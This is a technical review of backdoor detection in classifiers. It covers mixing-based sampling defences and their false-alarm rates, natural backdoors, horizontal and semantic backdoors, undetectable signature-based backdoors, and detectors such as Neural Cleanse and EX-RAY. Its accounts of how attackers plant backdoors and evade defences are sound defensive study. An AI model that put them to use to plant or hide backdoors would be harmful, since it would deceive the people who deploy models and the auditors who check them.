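An ordinary classifier is never trained on mixtures of two classes, so training doesn't correct strange outputs on them. It also has to assign each mixture a label from its list because it can't output "both" or "neither".

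Suppose a probe joins half of an airplane picture, including some blue sky, to half of a cat picture. Many bird pictures show an animal against the sky, so a clean model might give both originals fairly high bird scores. To use invented numbers, the logits for airplane, bird and cat might be 10, 7 and 1 for the airplane picture, and 1, 6 and 10 for the cat picture. If the mixture's logits are the averages of these, they are 5.5, 6.5 and 5.5. The model then labels the mixture as a bird, even though it classifies both originals correctly. The backdoor in the first section worked by the same arithmetic, but here the high bird scores come from ordinary photographs.

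If 60% of the airplane pictures show enough sky, and a clean model classifies half of the mixtures made from those pictures as bird, the pair table will show bird for 30% of airplane-cat probes. That is higher than the 22.5% success rate of the weakest backdoor that Lin and colleagues tested.

Other pairs that include airplane can help explain such a result. Deer, dogs, frogs and horses would probably have the same effect as cats, while automobiles, ships and trucks would not. If those four animals also produce bird 30% of the time and the three vehicles never do, bird's average share over the seven partners is 17%. The more careful version of the pair table subtracts this average, which reduces the airplane-cat result from 30% to 13%.

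CIFAR-10 classes share features. For example, dogs, cats, horses and frogs all have eyes and legs, as Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) point out in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. In backdoored models, they measured how similar the internal features of images were to the target class's characteristic features, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.24 to 0.39 for images of other classes and 0.50 to 0.77 for images of the target class.

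Researchers who train models on mixed data call a related problem manifold intrusion. Under the definition *GenLabel* (2022) adopts, it occurs when a mixture of two classes coincides with a real example of a third. *inversedMixup* (2026) calls this "outside" intrusion and adds "inside" intrusion, where a mixture really belongs to only one of its two sources. Only the outside kind matters for the sampling defence. *inversedMixup* also inspected mixed texts manually and found intrusion to be widespread at every mixing ratio, so the problem is not limited to images.

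*Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) gives some contrary evidence. It measured how far mixtures of CIFAR-100 images lie from the nearest real example of a third class. The distance was nearly the same for five ways of mixing, and the paper suggests that most mixtures fall into empty space between the classes. But a classifier assigns a label to every point in that space, so a mixture can be labeled a bird even if it is far from any real bird.

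### What ten models can establish

Lin and colleagues found a threshold that separated four clean models from six backdoored ones. This is unlikely to be luck. If the scores were unrelated to backdoors, the chance of all six backdoored models scoring above all four clean ones would be 1 in 210.

The test says much less about how often the defence makes mistakes. If a detector raises false alarms on a fraction p of clean models, it will pass four independent clean models with probability (1 − p)⁴. This falls to 5% when

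p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.53

so a false-alarm rate of up to about 53% is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. The same calculation for six backdoored models gives an upper bound of 39% on the share of backdoors that the defence misses.

Both bounds assume that the detector was fixed before the test, but Lin and colleagues set the threshold using the scores of the same ten models, and they don't report when they chose the formula for rule intensity. Tuning a detector on its own test models usually makes it look more accurate than it is, so the bounds are probably optimistic. The ten models also share one dataset and one task, which makes them a poor sample of the models a defender might encounter.

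In the second test, the defence detected all six backdoored models from the experiments on training methods. This may add no new evidence, because the paper does not say whether these are the same six models as in the first test. If they are different models and the threshold was the same, twelve detections without a miss would lower the bound on the miss rate from 39% to 22%. The bound on false alarms would not change.

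To show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, a defender needs to choose a threshold in advance and then test 59 clean models without a single alarm. Even 5% may be too high if backdoors are rare. If one model in 100 has a composite backdoor, and the defence detects every one but also flags 5% of clean models, about five of every six alarms are false.

### More classes give more accidental rules

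A candidate rule consists of two classes and a third that they might induce, so K classes give K(K − 1)(K − 2)/2 candidates. A natural rule, such as airplane and cat giving bird, is a stable property of the model, unlike an excess that appears in the probes by chance. Using more probes therefore gives a more precise measurement of the rule but doesn't make it disappear.

Suppose the candidate rules in a clean model are independent, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding a fixed strength threshold. The figure is invented.

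| Task | Candidate rules | Expected natural rules above the threshold | Chance of a false alarm | Chance per rule that would keep false alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 360 | 0.04 | 4% | 1 in 7,200 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 37,023 | 3.7 | 98% | 1 in 740,000 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1.05 billion | 105,000 | Nearly 100% | 1 in 21 billion |

A threshold that works for CIFAR-10 would therefore reject almost every clean traffic-sign model. The table probably exaggerates the growth, because in a larger model the answers for each pair are spread over more third classes, so each class is less likely to dominate. If the chance per pair instead stays constant at 1 in 1,250, the false-alarm rate for traffic signs is 51%, and the face model would still have about 660 natural rules above the threshold.

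The defender can raise the threshold as the number of classes grows, but this makes weak backdoors harder to find. For example, a defender who flags a pair only if the model classifies at least half of the pair's mixtures as the same third class would miss the backdoor with a 22.5% success rate.

### Natural backdoors in ordinary models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for backdoor-like weaknesses in models trained on clean data. They examined 56 models from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse program code. For each known type of planted backdoor, they used optimisation to search for a similar trigger that worked without being planted.

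They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. For instance, the word "tomatoes" made one model classify 90% of positive film reviews as negative. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315, all of them patch triggers.

Tao and colleagues searched for several types of backdoor, and composite ones seemed the easiest to find. On 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, the best composite trigger succeeded 99.95% of the time on average, compared with 88.31% for patches. A quick reader could conclude that every clean model has a nearly perfect composite backdoor, which would make the sampling defence useless.

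However, the composite trigger that Tao and colleagues used is a single pattern that replaces half of a picture of any class, and the optimiser can choose its pixels freely to push the model towards the target label. The sampling defence looks for a different kind of trigger. Tao and colleagues call the 99.95% success rate unsurprising, since replacing half an image gives the search so much freedom. They did not join ordinary photographs of two classes and count how often the model predicted a third, so their figure does not measure the false-alarm rate of the sampling defence.

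Tao and colleagues also studied what causes natural backdoors. They built triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on models with other architectures trained on the same dataset. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. They conclude that natural backdoors come mainly from the dataset, although the architecture and training settings also have some effect. They do not report separate transfer results for half-image triggers. But if natural rules between classes also come mainly from the dataset, clean models trained on the same data should share many of them, and a defender can use this overlap to recognise natural rules.

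### Discounting a class's ordinary features

Many detectors compute a score for each class and flag the model if one class stands out. Yang and colleagues point out that a class with unusually strong or distinctive features can stand out in a clean model. For example, Lin and colleagues note that adding deer antlers to almost any picture can make a clean model classify it as a deer. In a backdoored model, such a class can also hide the real target by scoring just as high.

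Yang and colleagues' remedy, class subspace orthogonalization, makes the detector search for evidence outside a class's ordinary features. They first explain it for a linear classifier that gives class k the score wₖ · y, where y is a list of features. A basic detector finds the y of length 1 that gives each class its highest score. They assume that the weights wₖ of an unattacked class are a weighted sum of the feature lists of its own training images. If the detector is restricted to y at right angles to all those lists, the class's score is always zero. The target class's weights also include a contribution from images with the trigger, and part of this contribution remains under the restriction, so only the target class has a score above zero.

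In a real network the separation is only approximate. The method uses ten clean images per class to learn which internal features the model needs to recognise that class. It then adds a penalty to the detector's search. For MMBD, a detector that looks for the input with the largest lead for one class's logit, the search minimises

−[zₜ(x) − max zⱼ(x)] + λCₜ(x)

where the maximum is over all classes j other than t. Cₜ(x) is the average similarity between the features of the input x and the ordinary features of class t, with negative values counted as zero, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

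Yang and colleagues tested several detectors on ten clean models per dataset, running each detector five times on every model. The table shows the share of runs that raised a false alarm, before and after they added the penalty. PT-RED looks for the smallest change that turns images of one class into another.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBD | 14% → 4% | 24% → 14% | 22% → 12% |
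| PT-RED | 38% → 28% | 58% → 34% | 0% → 0% |
| Neural Cleanse | 28% → 30% | 38% → 26% | 90% → 72% |

False alarms became less frequent in seven of the nine cases, which supports the idea that ordinary class features cause many of them. But five runs on the same model are not independent tests, and with only ten models, a detector that raised no alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

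Their experiments do not include the composite attack of Lin and colleagues. The sampling defence could use a similar correction by joining half an airplane image to a blank half and recording how often the model classifies the result as a bird. This would show whether the airplane half alone favours that class, but it would not prevent false alarms from a natural rule that needs both the sky and the cat.

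### Calibrating the threshold on clean models

A more direct approach is to train several clean reference models on the same data, with the same architecture and settings, and run the sampling defence on all of them. The defender then rejects the suspect model only if it scores higher than every reference model. If the suspect is clean and its training differed from theirs only by chance, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With N reference models, the false-alarm rate is therefore

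1 / (N + 1)

This gives 20% for four reference models, 5% for 19 and 1% for 99. The growing number of candidate rules is no longer a problem, because a strong rule had just as many chances to appear in each reference model.

The defender can also compare individual entries in the pair tables. If the suspect model classifies 30% of airplane-cat mixtures as bird, and the reference models do so for 25% to 35%, the pattern probably comes from the data. If the suspect model classifies 81% of airplane-automobile mixtures as bird, and no reference model does so for more than 3%, the data alone probably doesn't explain the result.

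This is difficult mainly because it requires the training data, which a defender with only the finished model does not have. Reference models trained on other data could have different natural rules. The training settings also matter. Tao and colleagues found that training with smaller batches of images lowered the success of their natural triggers by around 20%.

Training the reference models also takes a long time. If each took 13.2 hours, as the backdoored face model did, 19 would take more than ten days. Lin and colleagues similarly note that Universal Litmus Patterns, a detector that needs only a few forward passes per suspect model, requires hundreds of trained models to set up.

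The data must also be free of poison. If an attacker has tampered with a public dataset, reference models trained on it may learn the same backdoor, and the suspect model will look normal beside them. A defender who has clean data, the training recipe and enough computing power could use a reference model instead of the suspect. Calibration therefore makes most sense for an auditor who checks many models trained on the same data and can reuse the threshold.

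### Whether a natural rule is a defect

Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both. To search for a natural backdoor, the attacker needs only a copy of the clean model and a small number of images. If a face-recognition system identifies persons A and B together as person C, they can open C's door whether or not anyone planted the backdoor.

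Many of the defender's test images are unlike anything the system will receive in use. A picture that is half cat and half airplane has no correct label in CIFAR-10, and a strange answer to it may never matter. Tao and colleagues' definition of a backdoor requires that the trigger not change how a person would classify the picture. It is doubtful that a trigger replacing half of the picture meets that condition.

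Whether the finding is a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know. For an auditor checking whether a supplier tampered with a model, a natural rule is a false alarm and could lead to an unfair accusation. For the operator of a door lock, the same rule is a real weakness if it also works with photographs the camera could take. The operator can test this by photographing A and B together in several positions.

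The remedy also depends on whether the rule is planted or natural. Replacing a model from a dishonest supplier removes a planted backdoor, but a new model trained on the same data may have the same natural rule. Repairing the model may also be difficult. When Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model to resist natural patch triggers, the success rate of those triggers fell from 95% to 27%, but half-image triggers still worked 100% of the time. A simpler protection for the door lock is to reject any photograph with more than one face, which blocks both planted and natural rules if the system counts the faces correctly.

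## Backdoors whose trigger is not a combination of classes

Mixing ordinary classes reveals a backdoor only if the mixtures contain its trigger. They can contain composite triggers, because every part of such a trigger is on the model's label list. In rare cases the mixing itself creates the trigger, as with the backdoor that responded to the seam between two half-images. Mixtures generally don't contain triggers that are patches, filters, objects the model has no label for, or attributes such as a smile. A defender may still activate one of these backdoors by accident, but the unexpected predictions then form a different pattern from those of a composite backdoor.

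### Which triggers a mixture can contain

A trigger that is a fixed patch, such as a small white square in one corner, is usually absent from clean images and therefore from mixtures of them. If a clean image happens to contain something similar, for example a white sign in the right place, the model would give the target label to most mixtures that keep that part of the image, whatever the class of the other image. A defender who records the source images as well as their classes would notice that one image accounts for nearly all the unexpected target labels.

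Other triggers change the whole image. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) mentions rotation, reflections and changes to an image's frequencies, and also tests a warp, which bends the picture. Cutting and joining clean images produces none of these. A mixer that rotates or overlays pictures might produce something similar, since laying one photograph faintly over another looks much like a reflection in a window. The target label would then appear for many different class pairs with this mixer but not with the others, which is another reason to keep a separate table for each mixer.

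Some backdoor patches work only on certain source classes. For example, a white square might make a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. Mixing clean pictures supplies the stop sign but usually not the square, so the test would usually miss this backdoor. If one clean picture of a yield sign contained a similar square, the model would predict a speed-limit sign only when the defender combined that picture with a stop sign. This would look like a composite backdoor triggered by yield signs and stop signs together, and the defender would have to repeat the test with other yield signs to find the mistake.

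A trigger can also be a natural object outside the label set, such as sunglasses in a face-recognition system. Mixtures contain sunglasses if the defender's photographs do, but in that case the unmixed photographs would also set off the backdoor. If a fraction q of the clean images shows the object, a mixture of two images contains it with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − q)²

or about 2q when q is small. Mixing therefore doubles the chance per query at best, and cropping reduces it again. It would be simpler to look through the clean test images that the model gets wrong and check whether they have an object in common.

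Attributes such as smiling or rain appear in pictures of many classes. A backdoor triggered by smiling alone would misclassify so many clean photographs that accuracy tests would reveal it, so an attacker has reason to combine the attribute with something rarer. Any accidental activations would occur in pictures with the attribute, whatever their class. Neither the averaged charts nor the pair table would show this pattern clearly, because both group the results by class.

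### The horizontal class backdoor

Ma and colleagues built a backdoor that requires both a trigger and an attribute unrelated to the model's task. In their introductory example, a face-recognition system identifies anyone who wears sunglasses and smiles as the administrator. Neither sunglasses nor a smile has any effect alone.

Let x be an image with correct label y, let T(x) be the same image with the trigger added, and let t be the target label. The backdoored model f gives

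- f(x) = y for every image without the trigger
- f(T(x)) = t if x has the attribute
- f(T(x)) = y if x does not have it

Ma and colleagues call this a horizontal class backdoor because the attribute occurs across classes. They call a backdoor vertical if its trigger works on any image of an affected class, and they count composite backdoors as vertical.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to images with the attribute and gives them the target label. The attacker also adds the trigger to images without the attribute but keeps their correct labels. These images, called cover samples, are counterexamples like those that stopped single words from activating a language model's backdoor when its trigger had two parts.

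The main experiments used a white square as the trigger. The table shows the results when the attacker controlled the training. The last three columns give the share of images the model assigned to the target label.

| Task and attribute | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Square and attribute | Attribute only | Square only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, black paper | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
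| Traffic signs, rain | 98.2% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Faces, smile | 97.6% | 96.2% | 99.2% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Faces, open mouth | 96.5% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Faces, glasses | 96.7% | 97.3% | 97.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |

The attack was less precise when the attacker could only supply poisoned data. In the smile experiment its success rate was 92.6%, and the square without a smile activated the backdoor 9.6% of the time.

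Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the attribute can be seen as part of the trigger. In that sense the trigger has order two, like an airplane with an automobile, but neither part is a class. Combining two traffic-sign pictures may add rain, but it will not add the white square.

A version whose trigger has natural parts would be somewhat easier to detect. If a defender pastes a smiling person beside someone in sunglasses, the picture contains both parts of the trigger, although on different faces. Ma and colleagues don't report whether that would activate the backdoor. Even if it did, the hits would be spread over all pairs of people, with few for any one pair.

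A table of attributes would suit this case better than a table of classes. Ma and colleagues count 43 labelled attributes in the face collection they used. These form 903 pairs, many of which already occur in ordinary photographs. Such a table could reveal a combination of smiling and glasses, but not the white square.

Ma and colleagues backdoored an object detector, using a blue T-shirt as the trigger and rain as the attribute. The detector failed to report people who wore the T-shirt in the rain in 87 of 100 test images. It failed in only 5 of 100 images with the T-shirt but no rain, and in 4 of 100 with rain but a different T-shirt. The detector has a class for people but none for T-shirts or rain, so a defender who mixed its classes would produce this combination only by chance.

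Ma and colleagues tested the attack against eleven existing defences and concluded that none was robust. They attributed this to the defences' shared assumption that the trigger works on every image of an affected class. Neural Cleanse, whose search relies on this assumption, missed every backdoored model, and the patterns it reconstructed did not resemble the white square. STRIP missed at least 99.5% of the triggered traffic signs and 63% to 79% of the triggered faces. MNTD, which learns to recognise backdoored models from hundreds of examples, was wrong about half the time.

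Some defences had partial success. MOTH, which retrains a model to move its classes further apart, completely removed the backdoor from traffic-sign models in one setting, but reduced their accuracy to 47.4%. MMBD initially caught seven of ten backdoored models. Ma and colleagues then lowered the attack's success rate by roughly nine percentage points, to around 90%, and MMBD missed all ten of the new models.

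### Semantic backdoors and the mystery-shopping test

An attacker can also use a category of unfamiliar images as the trigger. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 model to classify fruit and vegetables as horses. They call a backdoor semantic if certain natural inputs from outside the training data make the model predict a particular class. Earlier semantic attacks used triggers such as green cars and cars with racing stripes. No mixture of the ten CIFAR-10 classes contains fruit, so mixing classes would not produce this trigger.

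Berta and colleagues propose a test in which a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer. It orders a model from a company that trains models for others, and it specifies the data and the training recipe. Knowing both is the method's central assumption. The authority can't simply train the model itself and look for any difference, because two honest training runs also differ, for instance through the order in which parallel processors finish their work. It therefore has to find out how much difference is normal:

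1. The authority trains 14 clean reference models with different random seeds, and 14 reference models with various semantic backdoors.
2. It runs the company's model and each clean reference model on the same set of images. For each image, it computes 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (|z₁| |z₂|), where z₁ and z₂ are the two models' lists of logits. The result is zero if both lists have the same proportions.
3. The standard deviation of these values over all the images is the distance between the two models.
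4. The median distance from the clean reference models is the suspect's score.
5. The authority rejects the model if its score exceeds the threshold that best separates the clean reference models from the backdoored ones.

The method does not require the authority to guess the trigger. In the experiments, the backdoor in the suspect model came from categories that the authority did not know. Berta and colleagues planted each backdoor by choosing a class at random and adding images of an unrelated category to it.

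The table uses Youden's J to compare the method, run on ordinary test images, with two existing detectors. Youden's J is the share of backdoored models detected plus the share of clean models accepted, minus 1. Perfect detection gives 1, and guessing gives 0 on average. Imagenette is a ten-class selection from ImageNet. In adversarial training, the company trains the model on images altered to mislead it, which makes it harder to fool.

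| Detector | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference models | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| K-Arm (the bandit method of Shen and colleagues) | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EX-RAY, better of two settings | not reported | not reported | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Each result for the reference method is based on 28 models, so a J of 0.86 means it classified 26 correctly. Even the perfect results are compatible with a true J as low as 0.80. The comparison is also uneven because K-Arm and EX-RAY don't need the training recipe or reference models. K-Arm also looks for small triggers, which semantic backdoors don't have.

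The results depend heavily on the choice of images. Besides test images, Berta and colleagues tried images generated from the suspect model. They searched for images that the model confidently assigns to a class but whose internal features differ from those of the class's real images. For the model that classified fruit as horses, this produced fruit-like pictures. On a face-recognition task with 100 people, however, the generated images gave a J of only 0.07, compared with 0.71 for the training images.

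The generated images were most useful against a company that knows the detection method. Such a company can first train a clean model and then train the backdoored model to imitate the clean model's logits on ordinary images. In a test that included models trained this way, the generated images reached a J of 0.68 with 28 reference models and 0.72 with 180, while test images reached 0.39 and 0.48. A J of 0.72 means the method classified 43 of the 50 test models correctly.

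Berta and colleagues estimate that the method costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, although the authority can reuse its reference models as long as the test remains secret. A company that recognises the test can deliver a model without a backdoor just for the test. The method can also reject a model that has no backdoor if the company cut training short to save money, although a customer might want to know that too. It does not work for models trained on a company's private data, because the authority cannot build the reference models without that data.

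The approach might also help with composite backdoors, which Berta and colleagues consider a kind of semantic backdoor. But they did not test it on any, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

The sampling defence might expose a semantic backdoor by accident. They observed that many of the backdoored models also tended to assign unfamiliar images to the poisoned class, even when the images were unrelated to the attack. A picture that is half cat and half truck is unfamiliar too, so the model might classify many such mixtures as horses. Horse would then appear as a third class for many unrelated pairs, without any one pair standing out. This would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because clean models also assign unfamiliar images to some classes much more often than to others.

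### How many probes a rare trigger takes

Suppose a single probe activates the backdoor with probability p. It misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent probes all miss with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

The composite backdoor on CIFAR-10 uses a mixture of an airplane and an automobile as its trigger. Two randomly drawn images form this pair 2% of the time, and the backdoor succeeds on 80.8% of these mixtures if the defender has the right mixer, so p is about 1.6%. The table compares this with three rarer triggers. The second row uses a hypothetical object that activates the backdoor every time it appears. The last row assumes a trigger of 64 black or white pixels, each of which matches by chance half the time.

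| Trigger | Chance per probe | Chance that 10,000 probes all miss | Probes for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane and automobile, 10 classes | 1.6% | Practically zero | 184 |
| Object present in one probe in 10,000 | 0.01% | 37% | 30,000 |
| Two particular people, 1,283 classes | 1 in 950,000 | 99% | 2.9 million |
| Exact pattern of 64 pixels | 1 in 18 quintillion | Practically 100% | 55 quintillion |

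At the faster of the two speeds estimated earlier, 2,275 probes per second, the last row would take about 770 million years.

Even if a probe sets off the backdoor, a single strange answer looks like an ordinary error, and the defender still has to recognise what caused it. This is easy for a composite trigger, because the defender knows which two classes went into the probe and can test them again. If the trigger is an unlisted object, the defender would have to work out what several misclassified pictures have in common.

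The formula assumes that probes are independent, but mixtures that reuse the same images are not. A defender can make a huge number of mixtures from 400 clean images. But if the trigger is an object that appears in one photograph in 1,000, there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 images contains it. In that case p is zero for every mixture the defender can make, so more probes will not help.

Some detectors that examine a network's internal workings have a similar limitation. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) look for backdoors in models that identify malicious network traffic. Their method groups records by how strongly each input feature contributed to the model's answer. It needs data that already contains the trigger, although in their experiments it was enough for 1% of the records to contain it.

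If 10,000 independent probes all fail to trigger a backdoor, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a probe triggering one is below about 0.03%. This bound applies only to probes generated in the same way. An attacker includes the trigger deliberately, so a trigger that the defender's probes would almost never contain can still work every time the attacker uses it.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

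*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from every practical test of this kind. The method uses digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. The sender computes a signature for each message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key.

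Their example is a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. To plant the backdoor, the company treats part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature z. It then adds a signature check to the original classifier h. The new classifier h̃ works as follows:

- If z is a valid signature for m, h̃(m, z) is the answer the company wants.
- Otherwise, h̃(m, z) = h(m, z).

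The company can now sell a customer small changes that guarantee an application's approval, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the bank sees nothing unusual in its accuracy tests.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor triggered by a valid digital signature can be added to a classifier produced by any training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and although nobody has proved that they exist, much of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. A tester whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the key's length has only a negligible probability of doing this.

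Under this assumption, no efficient procedure can detect every backdoor by querying the model, because it would have to distinguish h̃ from h, which the proof shows is impossible. Better mixers, covering arrays and bandit searches don't change this, since they all rely on efficiently chosen queries.

The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable in this way. A tester with the right mixer has a 95% chance of activating the CIFAR-10 composite backdoor within 184 random probes, so it is easy to find inputs on which the clean and backdoored models differ.

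Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that the inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor must be vanishingly rare in the ordinary data. Common natural combinations don't meet this condition. For example, the umbrella backdoor of Zhao and colleagues works only if more than 0.9% of the training photographs satisfy its rule, and a random sample of about 330 photographs from the same source would have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Images that join an airplane to an automobile don't occur in the CIFAR-10 data at all, but a tester can still test for the composite backdoor by making the combination from two clean images.

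A defender who can read the model's code or weights still can't find an input that activates the signature-based backdoor, but may be able to spot the signature check itself, which Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide. They also describe another backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data. The attacker plants it by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Their proofs for this backdoor cover certain simple networks with one hidden layer and rest on further assumptions about hard mathematical problems.

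An attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of training examples. These attacks work only if the training procedure learns the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so an attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

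Kaneko's result assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, so it does not make random testing more powerful. Kaneko notes that an attacker can make such examples hard to obtain by using a sparse trigger. The result also gives little assurance to someone who buys a finished model, because the seller could have written the backdoor directly into the weights.

Because detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also study how to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The user adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's outputs. This works if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise. A large change would require so much noise that the model would no longer work. The method is therefore poorly suited to a composite backdoor on CIFAR-10, where the trigger takes up the whole picture.

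## Detectors that do not enumerate combinations

Some detectors look for composite backdoors without testing combinations of classes. They examine the model's internal features or use optimisation to construct a trigger, so the computation they need does not grow with the number of class pairs. The first scanners of this kind missed the composite attack, but two later methods detect it fairly often.

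### Why Neural Cleanse and ABS missed the attack

Lin and colleagues tested their backdoors against Neural Cleanse and ABS, which both rely on trigger inversion. For each class t, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern p and a mask m that together turn clean images into class t. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and controls how much of the image x the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

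The optimiser makes the mask as small as it can while the model still assigns nearly all the altered images to class t. A planted patch provides a shortcut to its target, so the target's mask is much smaller than the other classes' masks.

Neural Cleanse uses an anomaly index to measure how unusual a class's mask size is. The index is the distance between that size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2. Suppose the masks for ten classes cover 20, 62, 66, 70, 74, 78, 82, 86, 90 and 94 pixels. The median size is 76 and the median distance from it is 10, so the 20-pixel mask has an index of 56 / 14.8, or about 3.8. If the smallest mask covered 60 pixels, its index would be only 1.1.

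Lin and colleagues measured an index of 1.37 for a clean model and 1.26 for a composite-backdoored one, so the backdoored model looked slightly more normal. A composite backdoor gives the optimiser no small pattern to find. To make the model classify any CIFAR-10 picture as a bird through the backdoor, the pattern would have to contain both an airplane and an automobile, which would cover the whole picture. It is easier for the optimiser to draw part of a bird, which also works on a clean model.

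ABS raises the activation of one neuron at a time, keeps the others in the same layer fixed, and records which ones strongly increase the score of a single class. It then inverts a trigger for the most suspicious neurons. This suits a patch that works through one or a few neurons. A composite trigger probably works through many neurons that the model also uses to recognize ordinary airplanes and automobiles, and raising one of those alone should not make the model predict bird. This fits the results in the first section, where ABS missed the main backdoored model but detected the two that had learned to respond to the seam.

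Allowing larger triggers does not solve the problem, because large triggers also exist in clean models. In their 2021 paper on EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues ran ABS on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition organised by the US agency IARPA. With a size limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models. Even a small trigger can be effective in a clean model. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels resembling the eyes and beak of a junco made an ordinary ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos.

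### How EX-RAY separates planted triggers from natural ones

EX-RAY accepts large triggers but checks which features they change. In a clean model, a pattern that turns airplanes into birds has to work through the features that normally distinguish the two classes. In a composite-backdoored model, the pattern can supply features of an automobile instead. The method has four steps:

1. Another scanner, usually ABS, inverts a trigger that turns pictures of one class into another, for example airplanes into birds.
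2. EX-RAY finds the smallest set of internal features that separates ordinary airplane pictures from the same pictures with the trigger.
3. It also finds the smallest set that separates ordinary airplane pictures from ordinary bird pictures.
4. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger counts as natural. The model passes only if all its inverted triggers are natural.

To find each set, EX-RAY swaps features between pictures. Let g(x) be the features of picture x at a chosen layer and h the rest of the network. A mask M gives each feature a value from 0 (keep) to 1 (swap), with partial mixing in between. For an airplane picture a and a bird picture b, the mask has to satisfy

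h((1 − M) · g(a) + M · g(b)) = bird

h((1 − M) · g(b) + M · g(a)) = airplane

while the sum of its values stays as small as possible. In practice, the optimiser looks for one mask that works for many random pairs of pictures.

Both conditions are necessary because an inverted trigger can work by hiding the airplane instead of adding a bird. If EX-RAY only copied features from birds to airplanes, it could miss the features that the trigger suppressed, and would then misclassify a natural trigger as planted. Liu and colleagues give an example from a clean traffic-sign model, where the two one-way masks shared only one feature.

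Let M₁ be the mask for the two ordinary classes and M₂ the mask for the trigger. EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

so the shared part has to exceed 80% of the smaller mask. The following example uses invented values and gives the features names, although real internal features rarely have such clear meanings.

| Feature | Bird against airplane (M₁) | Trigger in a clean model (M₂) | Trigger in a backdoored model (M₂) |
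|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Feathers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Windscreen | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Overlap with M₁ | | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Overlap needed to count as natural | | 1.28 | 1.44 |

The optimiser may find two different masks that do the same job, so EX-RAY runs a second test in which it uses each mask in place of the other. If the predictions still change as intended in more than 80% of cases, the trigger also counts as natural.

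### EX-RAY's results on 200 models

In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (2022), Liu, Shen and colleagues tested EX-RAY on 100 clean models and 100 with composite backdoors. They planted the backdoors with Lin and colleagues' published code. The models covered five datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and YouTube Face.

ABS followed by EX-RAY classified 83% to 88% of the models correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 58% to 70% for ABS alone. Across the five datasets, the two together caught 92 of the 100 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 21 of the 100 clean ones. ABS alone caught 71 and wrongly flagged 45, even though Liu and colleagues gave it the size limit that worked best on the tested models.

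The improvement is large, but 21% is a high false-alarm rate for routine screening. If one model in 100 had a composite backdoor, a defender would reject about 23 clean models for every backdoored one.

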